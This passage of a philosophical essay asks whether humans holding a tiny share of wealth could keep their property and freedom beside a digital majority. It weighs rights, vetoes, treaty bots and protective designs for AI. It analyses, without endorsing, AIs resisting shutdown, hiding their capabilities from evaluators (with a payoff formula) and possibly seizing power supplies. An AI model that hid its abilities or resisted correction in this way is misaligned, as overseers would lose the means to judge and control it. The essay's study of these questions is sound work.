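Peru's landlords owned a huge share of the land, but this didn't save them once they lost their allies in government. The same was true of the English monasteries. These cases suggest that a large share isn't enough for safety, while small states show that a small share doesn't have to lead to dispossession. The survivors usually differed from the dispossessed in that the people with weapons needed them, were allied with them, or had to obey rules that somebody else could enforce.

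The human share of resources could still matter indirectly. Landlords who influenced legislatures did so partly with money, and humans with 0.01% of all wealth would find that harder if digital minds were competing for the same influence. Albertus's finding about democracies also can't be assumed to apply to a digital democracy, because the landlords were safer where the majority faced obstacles, and a digital majority might face none.

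Land is also unusual in that it cannot be hidden, so a study of land reform may exaggerate the risk to other kinds of wealth. But much of what humans would own in a digital economy might be shares or accounts, and whoever controlled the registers could cancel those faster than an army could seize land.

### States that need their people

In all these cases the governments and settlers who took property were human, and so were the soldiers, clerks and taxpayers they relied on. Kulveit and colleagues think this makes history a poor guide to a world where machines could do all that work. Even the worst governments have needed some people's cooperation, and regimes that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed.

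"Gradual Disempowerment" describes how people could lose their influence over institutions without any AI system seizing power. It distinguishes two ways in which people keep institutions working for them. They do so deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and as a side effect of being needed. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes has reason to educate them and keep them healthy. A state that depends on conscripts has reason to give them rights, and has to worry that soldiers and police officers may refuse to fire on a crowd.

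AI could remove each of these reasons. Governments could tax AI profits instead of wages, and automated police and armies wouldn't refuse orders out of sympathy. Surveillance systems could stop a rebellion before it started. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, this could happen without anyone wanting it. Companies and states would replace people because their competitors were doing so, and those that held out would fall behind.

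In the running example, humans would at least be rich enough to pay tax. But if humans and digital minds paid the same rate on what they owned, humans would contribute 0.01% of the total, so the state would lose almost no revenue if every human stopped paying. Generous public payments to humans would not solve the problem, because they would give the state economic leverage over the recipients.

Medieval England offers mixed evidence for the claim that governments serve people because they need them. The Black Death made labour scarce, and peasants used this to demand better terms. By the sixteenth century, about a third of all land was held on permanent leases at low fixed rents. Yet in a sample of 2,136 tenancies on monastic land, only 13% were of this kind. Monasteries needed workers too, but Heldring and colleagues attribute the difference to their greater success in resisting tenants'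 demands.

People can also be coerced because they are needed. Slave owners depended completely on slaves' labour, which gave them a reason to stop slaves from leaving. Conversely, many states support severely disabled people who will never work or fight. So being needed does not guarantee good treatment, and is not always necessary for it. Kulveit and colleagues only have to claim that being needed has usually helped, which is plausible. No society has ever stopped needing nearly all its people at once, so there is no direct evidence of how much would change if one did.

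### The comparison with oil states

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine look for indirect evidence in countries that depend on natural resources. They argue that governments with large oil revenues have less reason to invest in their citizens, because the money doesn't come from the citizens' work. AI could put every government and large company in this position. Kulveit and colleagues make the same comparison more briefly, using the political science term "rentier state" for a country that depends mainly on such income.

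Researchers dispute whether oil weakens accountability. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross examined 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that dependence on oil exports was associated with less democratic government. He suggested that governments with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, so people have less reason to demand a say, and that they can also spend more on repression.

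Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in 2011 that comparing countries with one another can mislead. Oil dependence may be a result of bad government rather than its cause, because a badly governed country may never have developed other industries. They instead followed countries over time, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and found no general tendency for rising resource income to make countries less democratic.

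Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) answered that looking at the long period as a whole hid a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil. After the nationalisations, the money went to governments, and they found that oil then did make dictatorships more likely to last. This is a reasonable explanation of why the two sides got different results, though the evidence comes from a few decades in which much else was changing.

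If the explanation is correct, the effect of AI on governments will depend on who receives the income. A state that owned the data centres would resemble an oil monarchy more closely than a state that taxed millions of shareholders would. The timing may matter too. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one.

This dispute concerns how countries are governed, and a government can be unaccountable without robbing anyone. Citizens of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates may be the closest present-day match for the humans in the running example. They are rich by world standards and pay no personal income tax. They can't vote their rulers out, but most of them keep what they own. Foreign workers greatly outnumber these citizens but have no power over the citizens' property, so a large majority isn't dangerous in itself if it lacks votes and weapons.

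Rich people in such countries can still be at their rulers' mercy. In November 2017 the Saudi authorities detained hundreds of princes and businessmen, many of them in the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh. The government called the detentions a campaign against corruption and later said it had recovered more than \$100 billion in settlements. Some of the detainees may well have been corrupt, but like the sultan's pashas in Harrington's reply to Hobbes, they had no independent court to protect them.

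The comparison with oil states may understate the danger to humans. Oil states still need human soldiers, officials and engineers, and their rulers have relatives and friends among the citizens. A digital state might lack even these restraints. However, digital minds, unlike human rulers, might have been designed to care about humans.

### AI and its owners in 2026

People are still necessary almost everywhere. According to Kulveit and colleagues, labour's share of income in the United States has stayed at around 60% for more than a century. An official measure that covers only American businesses outside farming fell from about 63% in 2000 to about 54% in 2025. Most of that decline came before AI could do much office work, and economists disagree about whether the cause is technology, trade, weaker unions or more powerful companies.

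Labour's share of income could stay steady for a long time and then drop quickly. Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, discusses scenarios by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. If there is no limit to how complex useful tasks can be, some work is always left for humans, and they keep their share at least initially. If there is a limit, machines eventually pass it and the share collapses. Societies could also reserve some jobs for humans, such as judge and priest, though this would reduce output.

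Nottingham adds that even the first scenario may not last, because high wages give companies a strong incentive to automate whatever humans still do. Kulveit and colleagues plot a simplified version of the second scenario, in which wages rise for a while and then collapse before machines can do everything. High wages today are therefore weak evidence that workers will keep their leverage.

Human wealth would then depend on owning things, and people own AI very unequally. The companies that develop it belong to founders, employees, investment funds and other shareholders. The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine tenths of the shares that American households hold. Control can be even more concentrated than ownership. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg owned about 13% of Meta but had about 61% of the votes. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimates that companies owned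 about 80% of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked, up from 40% in 2019. About three quarters of the total was in the United States.

No AI system legally owns any of this. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) cite the legal scholar Jack Balkin's observation that the law doesn't treat AI agents as having their own rights or responsibilities. Idaho and Utah bar legal personhood for AI by law, but Wyoming and Tennessee recognise certain organisations whose members let software make collective decisions.

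Arbel and colleagues go further and propose an "algorithmic corporation", which AI systems would run and which could own property, sign contracts and appear in court. Every such company would still need human owners whom the authorities could identify. The owners could take all the assets as dividends and wind the company up, so the AI managers could use its wealth only for as long as the owners let them.

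The power exercised through AI today still broadly belongs to the people and organizations that use it. If a bank uses AI to refuse loans, or a government uses it to pick out protesters, someone with no way to challenge the decision might well be dominated, in Pettit's sense, but by the bank or the government. AI systems sometimes act against their developers' wishes, and the results could be very harmful. But they run on computers that people and companies own, and so far these owners can retrain them or switch them off. A system would come closer to dominating people itself if it had resources that its operators couldn't reach, or if they depended on it so heavily that they no longer dared to stop it.

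One reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that the surplus from AI will stay in human ownership throughout the transition. On this view, no powerful society will give highly productive AI systems strong property rights until it is confident that they share human values. AI may run companies, but shareholders will still receive the profits, as they do today, even though most have little idea what their companies are doing. The main danger would then be a few people becoming far too powerful, rather than humans as a whole losing out.

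The prediction about legal rights seems sound for the near future, since most people would find it strange for a computer program to own a house. It is less certain that legal ownership would still give people control. Competition could push owners to hand over more and more decisions until they could no longer practically replace the systems making them. An AI system could also control money without owning it if a person let it use their name and bank account. Still, shareholders have delegated nearly everything to managers for generations and have mostly continued to get paid. The law lets them dismiss managers who cheat them, and there are other managers to hire. With AI managers, shareholders would have the same protection only if courts could enforce their orders and the replacement wasn't a copy of the system it replaced.

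If humans kept ownership throughout, the human share wouldn't fall, but most individuals could still end up in much the same position as in the running example. Arbel and colleagues think there is a good chance that, as things stand, the returns from automation will go to the few companies that develop and own the technology. If a few thousand people owned 99.99% of everything through such companies, and AI did their work and guarded their property, everyone else might be a hundred times richer than before but have almost no leverage over the owners. The argument about uncontrolled power would then apply to those owners instead of to a digital majority.

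## Whether safeguards can remove the exposure

Owning very little doesn't put people at anyone's mercy if something reliably restrains those who own the rest. The humans in the running example could therefore be protected by such a restraint, even if their share stayed at 0.01%. A safeguard could make expropriation less likely, or it could put the digital majority's power under a check that the majority can't lift at will, but it might do one without the other. In an early definition that *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes, Pettit required that a dominating party be able to interfere both at will and with impunity. Making digital minds fonder of humans would lower the risk of expropriation without changing what they could do with impunity. A court that was certain to punish expropriation would remove the impunity, even if expropriation was already rare.

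### One law for everybody

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people worry too much about whether future machines will share human values. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he gives three reasons why people fear foreigners: an ancient wariness of strangers, the prospect that richer people will outbid them, and war and theft. Humans already keep the peace with foreigners who have different values, mainly by making commitments and monitoring important acts, and he expects similar methods to work with robots. Being outbid matters for scarce things like houses with a sea view, but he thinks modest savings and secure property rights could support many descendants. Mohseni reports that Hanson has also suggested humans could live on retirement income from what they own.

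On this view, humans are safe because digital minds need the same law to protect them from each other. Digital minds would gain so little from seizing human property that they would lose on average if doing so raised the chance of a ruinous collapse of property rights by more than about one in ten thousand.

But robbing humans might not weaken the law among digital minds. In the nineteenth century, American courts kept enforcing contracts and land titles between settlers while the government broke up tribal land. Hanson's advice addresses this danger. He recommends that humans and robots live among one another, so that many alliances include both, and that they use the same institutions with as few formal differences in treatment as possible. Shared institutions help because voters can't easily strip humans of a protection that the voters also rely on.

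A law that never mentions humans can still ruin them, as a land tax designed for digital firms might. That is why Shulman thinks humans need some lasting favouritism, which is the kind of formal difference Hanson wants to avoid. Special protections keep reminding digital voters that humans are a separate, privileged group, but purely general laws will tend to suit digital minds. Which danger is greater probably depends on how much the two groups' needs differ, since humans who needed the same things as most digital minds would lose little by having no privileges.

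Under a shared law, if one digital mind robbed humans, the others would punish it. But a majority that controlled the legislature could change the law.

### Who enforces it

Mohseni objects more generally that if a law still binds after humans have lost their leverage, something must be enforcing it. The enforcer is either another AI, whose care for humans then matters, or a constraint inside the AI itself, which is a form of alignment. Binding law therefore still depends on alignment in whatever enforces it.

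This is correct, but an enforcer may not have to care about humans in particular. Other officers, judges and voters usually stop human police from robbing the people they protect, though few of them feel any affection for the victims. Digital police might likewise protect human homes because they wanted the same rule for their own. Mohseni's model allows for this, since institutions can protect a weak party by making conflict costly for the strong one. In the running example, a cost of more than 0.01% of what the AI could produce would protect everything humans own. But that cost would vanish if digital minds learned to treat humans as an exception.

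Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AI could make institutions extremely stable. They imagine "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce a treaty or constitution permanently. Exact copies of a mind committed to minority rights could staff every court, so the commitment wouldn't weaken as one generation of judges replaced another. The same technology could make a tyranny permanent.

A weaker party would need a reason to trust such an enforcer. Both sides could build it together and make it transparent, but this fails if one side can hide a flaw that the other can't find. Alternatively, the less sophisticated side could design it and the more sophisticated side inspect it. Humans would then have less reason to fear a hidden flaw, but they would have to be capable of designing a good enough enforcer. Both methods are therefore more likely to work if started early. Neither settles how humans would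 correct a treaty bot that faithfully enforced a mistake.

### Rights for AIs

Another approach is to give AIs something to lose. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) start from current law, under which an AI system is the property of the company that made it. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40%, and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the company has a strong reason to switch it off or reprogram it. A capable AI would have reason to resist, which would give people more reason to attack it. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to conflict.

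They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, much as corporations do. Courts could not enforce a promise between humans and AIs not to destroy each other, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue. But they could enforce billions of small bargains, such as computing power in return for a cure for a disease, and a side that attacked would lose all later bargains. In a three-round example, trade gives each side 4 units a round. The payoffs to each side are as follows, leaving out the option of breaking a contract without attacking.

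| | If the other side attacks | If the other side trades |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 2 | 10 |
| Trade | 0 | 12 |

Trading is now the best response to a partner who trades, but attacking is still the best response to an attacker. With these numbers, trading is the better choice only if the other side is less than 50% likely to attack. If trade lasted ten rounds and was worth 40, trading would be better unless an attack was more than about 94% likely. Most of the incentive to trade comes from the prospect of a long future together, and the law helps each side believe that the other expects one.

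All this depends on humans having something to offer. Salib and Goldstein think they might, even after AIs become better at everything. A lawyer who earns \$1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour still saves money by paying an accountant \$300. In the same way, an AI that was short of computer chips might pay people to look after its servers, because people don't need AI chips to live. If it was short of energy, it would do the work itself, since humans use energy less efficiently. Its best plan might then be to seize the power supply and let humans starve. Mohseni replies that the gains from trade fall to zero as AI stops depending on humans, and Salib and Goldstein agree that their proposal fails at that point.

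The proposal could also shrink the human share, because the right to own property is how digital minds could come to hold 99.99% of everything. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could make matters worse if an AI of moderate power used them to become so powerful that it neither feared humans nor gained from trading with them. They would therefore attach duties to the rights. AIs would have to keep records of how they used computing power. They could not buy weapons or political influence, or improve themselves without human oversight. Courts could fine AIs that broke these rules or ban them from markets. Courts would base the fine on how much the violation helped the AI escape control, because the violation might not have harmed anyone yet.

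As long as human courts can impose such penalties, they are a check that AIs can't lift at will. Salib and Goldstein would strengthen this check by increasing what AIs would lose by attacking humans. An imperfect off switch would help. In the running example, if a seizure gave humans even a 1% chance of shutting down the whole digital economy, digital minds would face an expected loss of about 1% for a gain of 0.01%.

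Salib and Goldstein don't think that giving AIs just a right not to be switched off would prevent conflict. Such a right benefits only the AIs, so humans couldn't credibly promise to keep respecting it as AI capabilities improved. The same reasoning applies to humans once they have nothing left to sell. A promise to leave their property alone would then benefit only them, and a digital majority that didn't care about them would have no more reason to keep it than humans would have to keep their promise to AIs.

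### Votes and vetoes

Digital minds could own nearly everything without having a vote. Salib and Goldstein point out that non-citizens and foreign companies can enforce contracts in American courts even though they lack some or all political rights. They add that few governments tax such groups so heavily that their property rights become worthless. They take no firm position on whether AIs should vote, but they oppose giving AIs an unrestricted right to reproduce, because AIs that could easily coordinate with many copies of themselves might no longer need peace with humans.

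Giving digital minds the vote becomes a problem once someone can manufacture minds that reliably support any cause. Bostrom and Shulman think societies must then either regulate the creation of digital minds or modify the rule of one person, one vote. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who copies themselves might have to share their own voting power with the copies.

In the earlier example of eighty trillion digital minds and eight billion humans, the effect of giving each clan of copies one shared vote would depend on the size of the clans.

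| Copies in each clan | Digital votes | Human share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 trillion | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 8 billion | 50% |
| 1 million | 80 million | 99% |

A rule against stuffing ballot boxes could therefore hand the government to humans, or do almost nothing if digital minds multiplied without copying.

Someone would also have to decide what counts as a copy. Arbel and colleagues describe an assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a household's internet connection, then works with models from several other companies, so it is hard to say how many actors are involved. Copies can merge or vanish, and identical copies can develop competing goals. Arbel and colleagues want to count AIs so that the law can hold the right one liable, but the same problem would be worse in an election. A clan could alter each copy slightly to gain votes, while copies that had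 become different over many years might reasonably resent having to share a single vote.

A human veto over laws on human property would avoid the counting problem, since humans could block a seizure even if they lost every vote. It would give a persistent minority real control over one subject, which an equal vote doesn't. A veto over all legislation would go much too far, because a group making up one ten-thousandth of voters could then stop digital minds from governing themselves. But a narrow veto would leave gaps. A digital state could redirect water supplies, or buy up land until humans couldn't afford any more, without passing a law about human property. Humans would also need a court willing to recognise that some general laws amount to expropriation.

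A veto lowers the risk of legal seizure, but it limits the majority's power only if the majority can neither repeal nor ignore it. Entrenching the veto in a constitution protects it from repeal. Whether the majority could ignore it depends again on the enforcers.

### Early terms and scarce inputs

Mohseni points out that a device for binding an AI to future terms is the result of a bargain, so its terms depend on who is strong when it is negotiated. Humans could therefore get the best terms while they still owned nearly everything. But the device must also bind an AI that may later be able to outthink whoever enforces it, so an early agreement can fail even if its terms are generous to humans.

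Humans might also fail to halt a highly capable AI in time because it hides its ability. Suppose they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and that few AIs are. Let $V$ be what the AI gains if humans let it continue, and $\eta$ the probability that evaluators catch it hiding its ability. Hiding is then worth $(1-\eta)V$ to the AI. If continuing is worth 100 units and evaluators have a 30% chance of catching it, the AI will hide whenever it loses less than 70 units by doing so. In Mohseni's model this is true of aligned AIs too, so hiding isn't evidence of bad intentions. He recommends that humans not base the decision to halt on capability alone, and that they monitor how much AI still depends on them for labour, chips and power.

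Salib and Goldstein also favour acting early, but they think the urgent step is to give AIs rights. While AIs are weak, people could still profit by forcing them to work entirely for human purposes. Giving up that profit would be a costly signal that humans intended to trade rather than attack. Humans might be able to combine the two kinds of early commitment by recognising AI property in exchange for enforceable guarantees for themselves.

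Humans could instead keep control of something AI can't replace. If digital minds couldn't make advanced chips, for example, human chipmakers could cut off the supply after a seizure. Digital minds couldn't remove this check at will, but it would last only until they learned to make the chips or do without them.

Mohseni warns that such control protects only those who hold it. Everyone else depends on how the holders treat them, which Mohseni describes as the alignment question applied to people. If three companies made all the chips, their owners could bargain for themselves and leave other humans with nothing. Spreading production among thousands of competing firms wouldn't help, because digital minds could buy from whichever firm demanded the least in return. To protect everyone, the suppliers would have to act together on behalf of all humans, perhaps through a public body that could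 withhold supplies only under known rules. Without those rules, the body would have unchecked power over both humans and digital minds.

### Minds that want to protect humans

Shulman and Bostrom suggest shaping what the majority wants instead, by creating a supermajority of digital minds that live well, want to uphold protections for humans, and preserve this aim when they design later generations.

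Competition needn't destroy such a majority if it punishes selfish minds reliably enough. When the monitors come from the same population, Mohseni's model of selection has a tipping point. Let $x_a$ be the share that protective minds leave to humans, $q_0$ the chance of catching a selfish mind when every monitor is honest, and $\sigma$ the fraction of its resources that it then loses. Selfish minds die out while they are rare, but they take over if their share of the population rises above

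$$z^\dagger=1-\frac{x_a}{\sigma q_0}.$$

If humans have 0.01% of resources and a selfish mind has a 1% chance of losing everything, the tipping point is 99%, so protective minds could recover even from being a very small minority.

The model assumes that protective minds pass on their aim faithfully. If digital minds redesigned themselves every week, and each redesign had a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing the aim for good, the aim would have less than a 2% chance of lasting eighty years. Minds that had kept the aim could repair isolated failures, but not one that affected every mind.

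A lasting protective majority might make expropriation less likely than any constitution could, but humans would still depend on the majority's goodwill and have no check on its power.

### A guardian that cannot want to harm anyone

Sparrow, who objects to kind masters, conceded that an AI would leave people free if it were incapable of wanting to harm them. Unlike a master who is only reliably kind, such an AI couldn't change its mind. Whether it would still dominate people depends on why it couldn't change its mind and on what it counted as harm.

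If the guardian could rewrite its own goals but had firmly decided not to, it would be restrained only by its own will, which Pettit does not count as a restraint. If its developers could rewrite it, they would have the uncontrolled power, and the guardian would be their tool. If nobody could rewrite it, the guardian would resemble a fixed law that enforced itself. Humans could then be free on the procedural view of republican freedom, but on the democratic view they would also have to share control over the guardian's rules.

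Even an incorruptible guardian might interfere a great deal. It could forbid mountaineering, or stop people from selling their homes, because it thought these choices would harm them. The guardian would therefore have to be unable to override people's own choices, as well as unable to want to harm them. Humans would also need some way to correct it when it misjudged which choices were theirs to make.

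Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, doubts that safeguards could remove the exposure. He argues that theories of good government depend on the unstated assumption that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. People can contest a decision only if they can tell when it is arbitrary, and can hold an authority to account only if they can judge its record. Like Sparrow, he concludes that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligence dominates people who can't contest its decisions.

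Rost assesses a superintelligent authority with limited powers on six dimensions, including accountability, correction and non-domination, and finds structural failures in four. He thinks better institutions could address two of these, by limiting what the authority may do and making the arrangement more resilient. He thinks the other two, that citizens couldn't understand the authority's reasons and that it would dominate them, call for new political theory. He also finds that separate checks start to fail together, because they all rely on the same human capacity for oversight. Auditors, courts and legislators overseeing a central bank can each catch what the others miss, but a superintelligence that could fool one of them might fool them all.

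The argument is more persuasive about government in general than about expropriation. People don't need to understand a mind's reasoning to notice that it has emptied their bank account or taken their house. A simple rule whose violations are visible, such as a ban on taking homes, is much easier for humans to oversee than the fairness of economic policy. Slow losses are harder to judge. If human savings bought 1% less each year because of thousands of regulations, people might never know whether anyone had intended it. They would need digital advisers independent of the guardian to find out.

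### Digital minds under a human veto

If exposure to uncontrolled power harms humans, it also harms any digital minds with comparable interests. A company today can switch off or rewrite its AI systems with the law's support. If some of those systems were digital minds, they would be more exposed than the humans in the running example, who own their homes. Bostrom and Shulman note that someone could create, imprison, mistreat or kill digital minds inside a private computer without anyone seeing. They suggest digital inspectors that could examine everything in the computer, report any crimes and then erase their own memories, so that legitimate secrets stay private.

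Several of the safeguards for humans would keep digital minds in this position. An off switch that works one time in a hundred is a useful deterrent for humans, but digital minds would live with people who could try to kill them all. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting AI rights early carries little danger, because people would probably override those rights if AIs did something frightening. That may reassure humans, but it also suggests that AIs would hold their property by human permission, like the powerless creatures that Hume imagined.

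Shulman and Bostrom offer two principles for judging such arrangements. Both concern beings that function alike and have the same conscious experiences:

- **Substrate non-discrimination:** such beings have equal moral status even if one has a biological brain and the other runs on a computer.
- **Ontogeny non-discrimination:** their status is also equal if one grew up from a baby and the other began as a programmer's design.

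The principles allow differences in treatment. A doctor might give a scarce life-saving treatment to a younger patient, who will benefit more, without thinking that older people matter less. Shulman and Bostrom's test is whether people would accept the same rule for humans in similar circumstances. If humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would probably limit births or require a deposit from parents. If humans could clone themselves before an election, societies would change the voting rules. Limits on reproduction and on votes for copies therefore needn't be unfair to digital minds.

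A permanent veto for biological humans is harder to defend. If a woman moved her mind into a computer and kept the same abilities and experiences, she would lose her veto because of what she was made of. Bostrom and Shulman mention possible exceptions to the principles, such as the philosopher Mary Anne Warren's view that relationships can raise a being's moral status, and they allow practical reasons to justify unequal legal treatment. But Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would be like a doctrine of racial supremacy.

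One answer would be to give the veto to vulnerable minds rather than to a species. Any mind that was slow, costly to keep alive and unable to copy itself could share it, whether it ran on neurons or chips. The woman in the computer might lose her veto, but only if she had become fast and easy to copy. This fits Shulman and Bostrom's comparison of humans with elderly and disabled people, whom most people think society should protect despite the expense.

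### Choosing what digital minds want

A protective supermajority seems to avoid this conflict because digital minds would happily accept human privileges, but Shulman and Bostrom recognise that engineering their consent may itself be wrong. Parents teach children to respect existing norms, but many people would object if parents edited an embryo's genes to make the child dutiful.

Shulman and Bostrom point to two differences between engineering a child and designing a digital mind. Parents can leave a child's natural inclinations alone, but programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, so they might as well choose good ones. An engineered child might also suffer because the implanted desire conflicted with deeper ones. Designers might be able to avoid this by making a digital mind more unified, or by adding respect for humans lightly enough to leave it free to pursue its other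 interests.

The first point shows that designers must choose, but not that they may choose whatever suits them. Parents who had to pick a child's character would still wrong the child by making it enjoy being exploited. The second point addresses inner conflict, but servitude is wrong for other reasons too. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that if an AI deserves moral consideration, its designers should give it self-respect rather than make it content with a low status. Bostrom and Shulman accept part of this worry. They don't think designing a mind's motives is generally wrong, but they warn that consent is unreliable protection when someone has engineered it, or when an unusually compliant mind can copy itself into a vast exploited underclass.

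Shulman and Bostrom's proposal is therefore easiest to defend if digital minds are designed to want to leave human property alone and pass fair laws, and are otherwise free to live as they like. Respecting humans' 0.01% would require them to give up very little, and most parents already try to teach their children a similar respect for other people's belongings. Creating minds that longed to serve humans would be much harder to justify, even if both kinds of mind said they were content.

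The designers' power over a mind would also have to end at some point, because if they could rewrite it whenever its loyalty weakened, they would dominate it for as long as it lived. Once that power ended, humans would have to trust the mind.

### Whether both sides could be free

Suppose that taking human property required the consent of most humans, and that changing the laws against deleting, copying or rewriting digital minds required the consent of most digital minds. Ordinary majorities would decide everything else. Treaty bots that both sides helped design would enforce the two vetoes, and neither side could alter the bots alone. Since neither side could then lift the checks on its own power at will, humans could own 0.01% of everything and still meet Pettit's standard in this respect.

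Both sides would give up some safety under such an arrangement. Humans couldn't switch off a digital mind just because it worried them, and digital minds couldn't take human land even if they had a much better use for it. Both might regret early rules that neither could change alone. The treaty bots would also need chips and energy, and a digital majority that supplied nearly all of these might be able to disable the bots by withholding them. So the bots would need their own supplies, which neither side could cut off.

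Humans and digital minds could also live under separate governments. Humans might govern Earth, for example, while digital minds govern the rest of the accessible universe. Each group would then have less need for a veto over the other's laws. But Bostrom and Shulman warn that a society with access to resources in space could soon dwarf one without it, leaving the smaller society powerless in a conflict. Humans on Earth would therefore still need something to restrain their larger neighbour.

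Salib and Goldstein hope that humans and AIs will eventually be like rival superpowers, each too strong for the other to attack. If both could reliably retaliate, neither could interfere with the other with impunity. Ordinary people and digital minds would still depend on leaders and weapons that they might not control, so each group would also need accountable government. Deterrence would also require human power to keep pace with that of AIs. Salib and Goldstein suggest investing in defensive technology and perhaps enhancing human abilities, for instance with brain-computer implants. If Rost is right that the gap in ability is itself the source of domination, narrowing that gap might protect human freedom more than any constitution would.

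A fair settlement would also have to last while power shifts from humans to digital minds. Humans have nearly all the power at first and may have very little later, so the period when each side can check the other could be short. Humans would have to secure their guarantees before that period ended. In return, they would have to give up the power to switch off or rewrite digital minds while they were still able to keep it.
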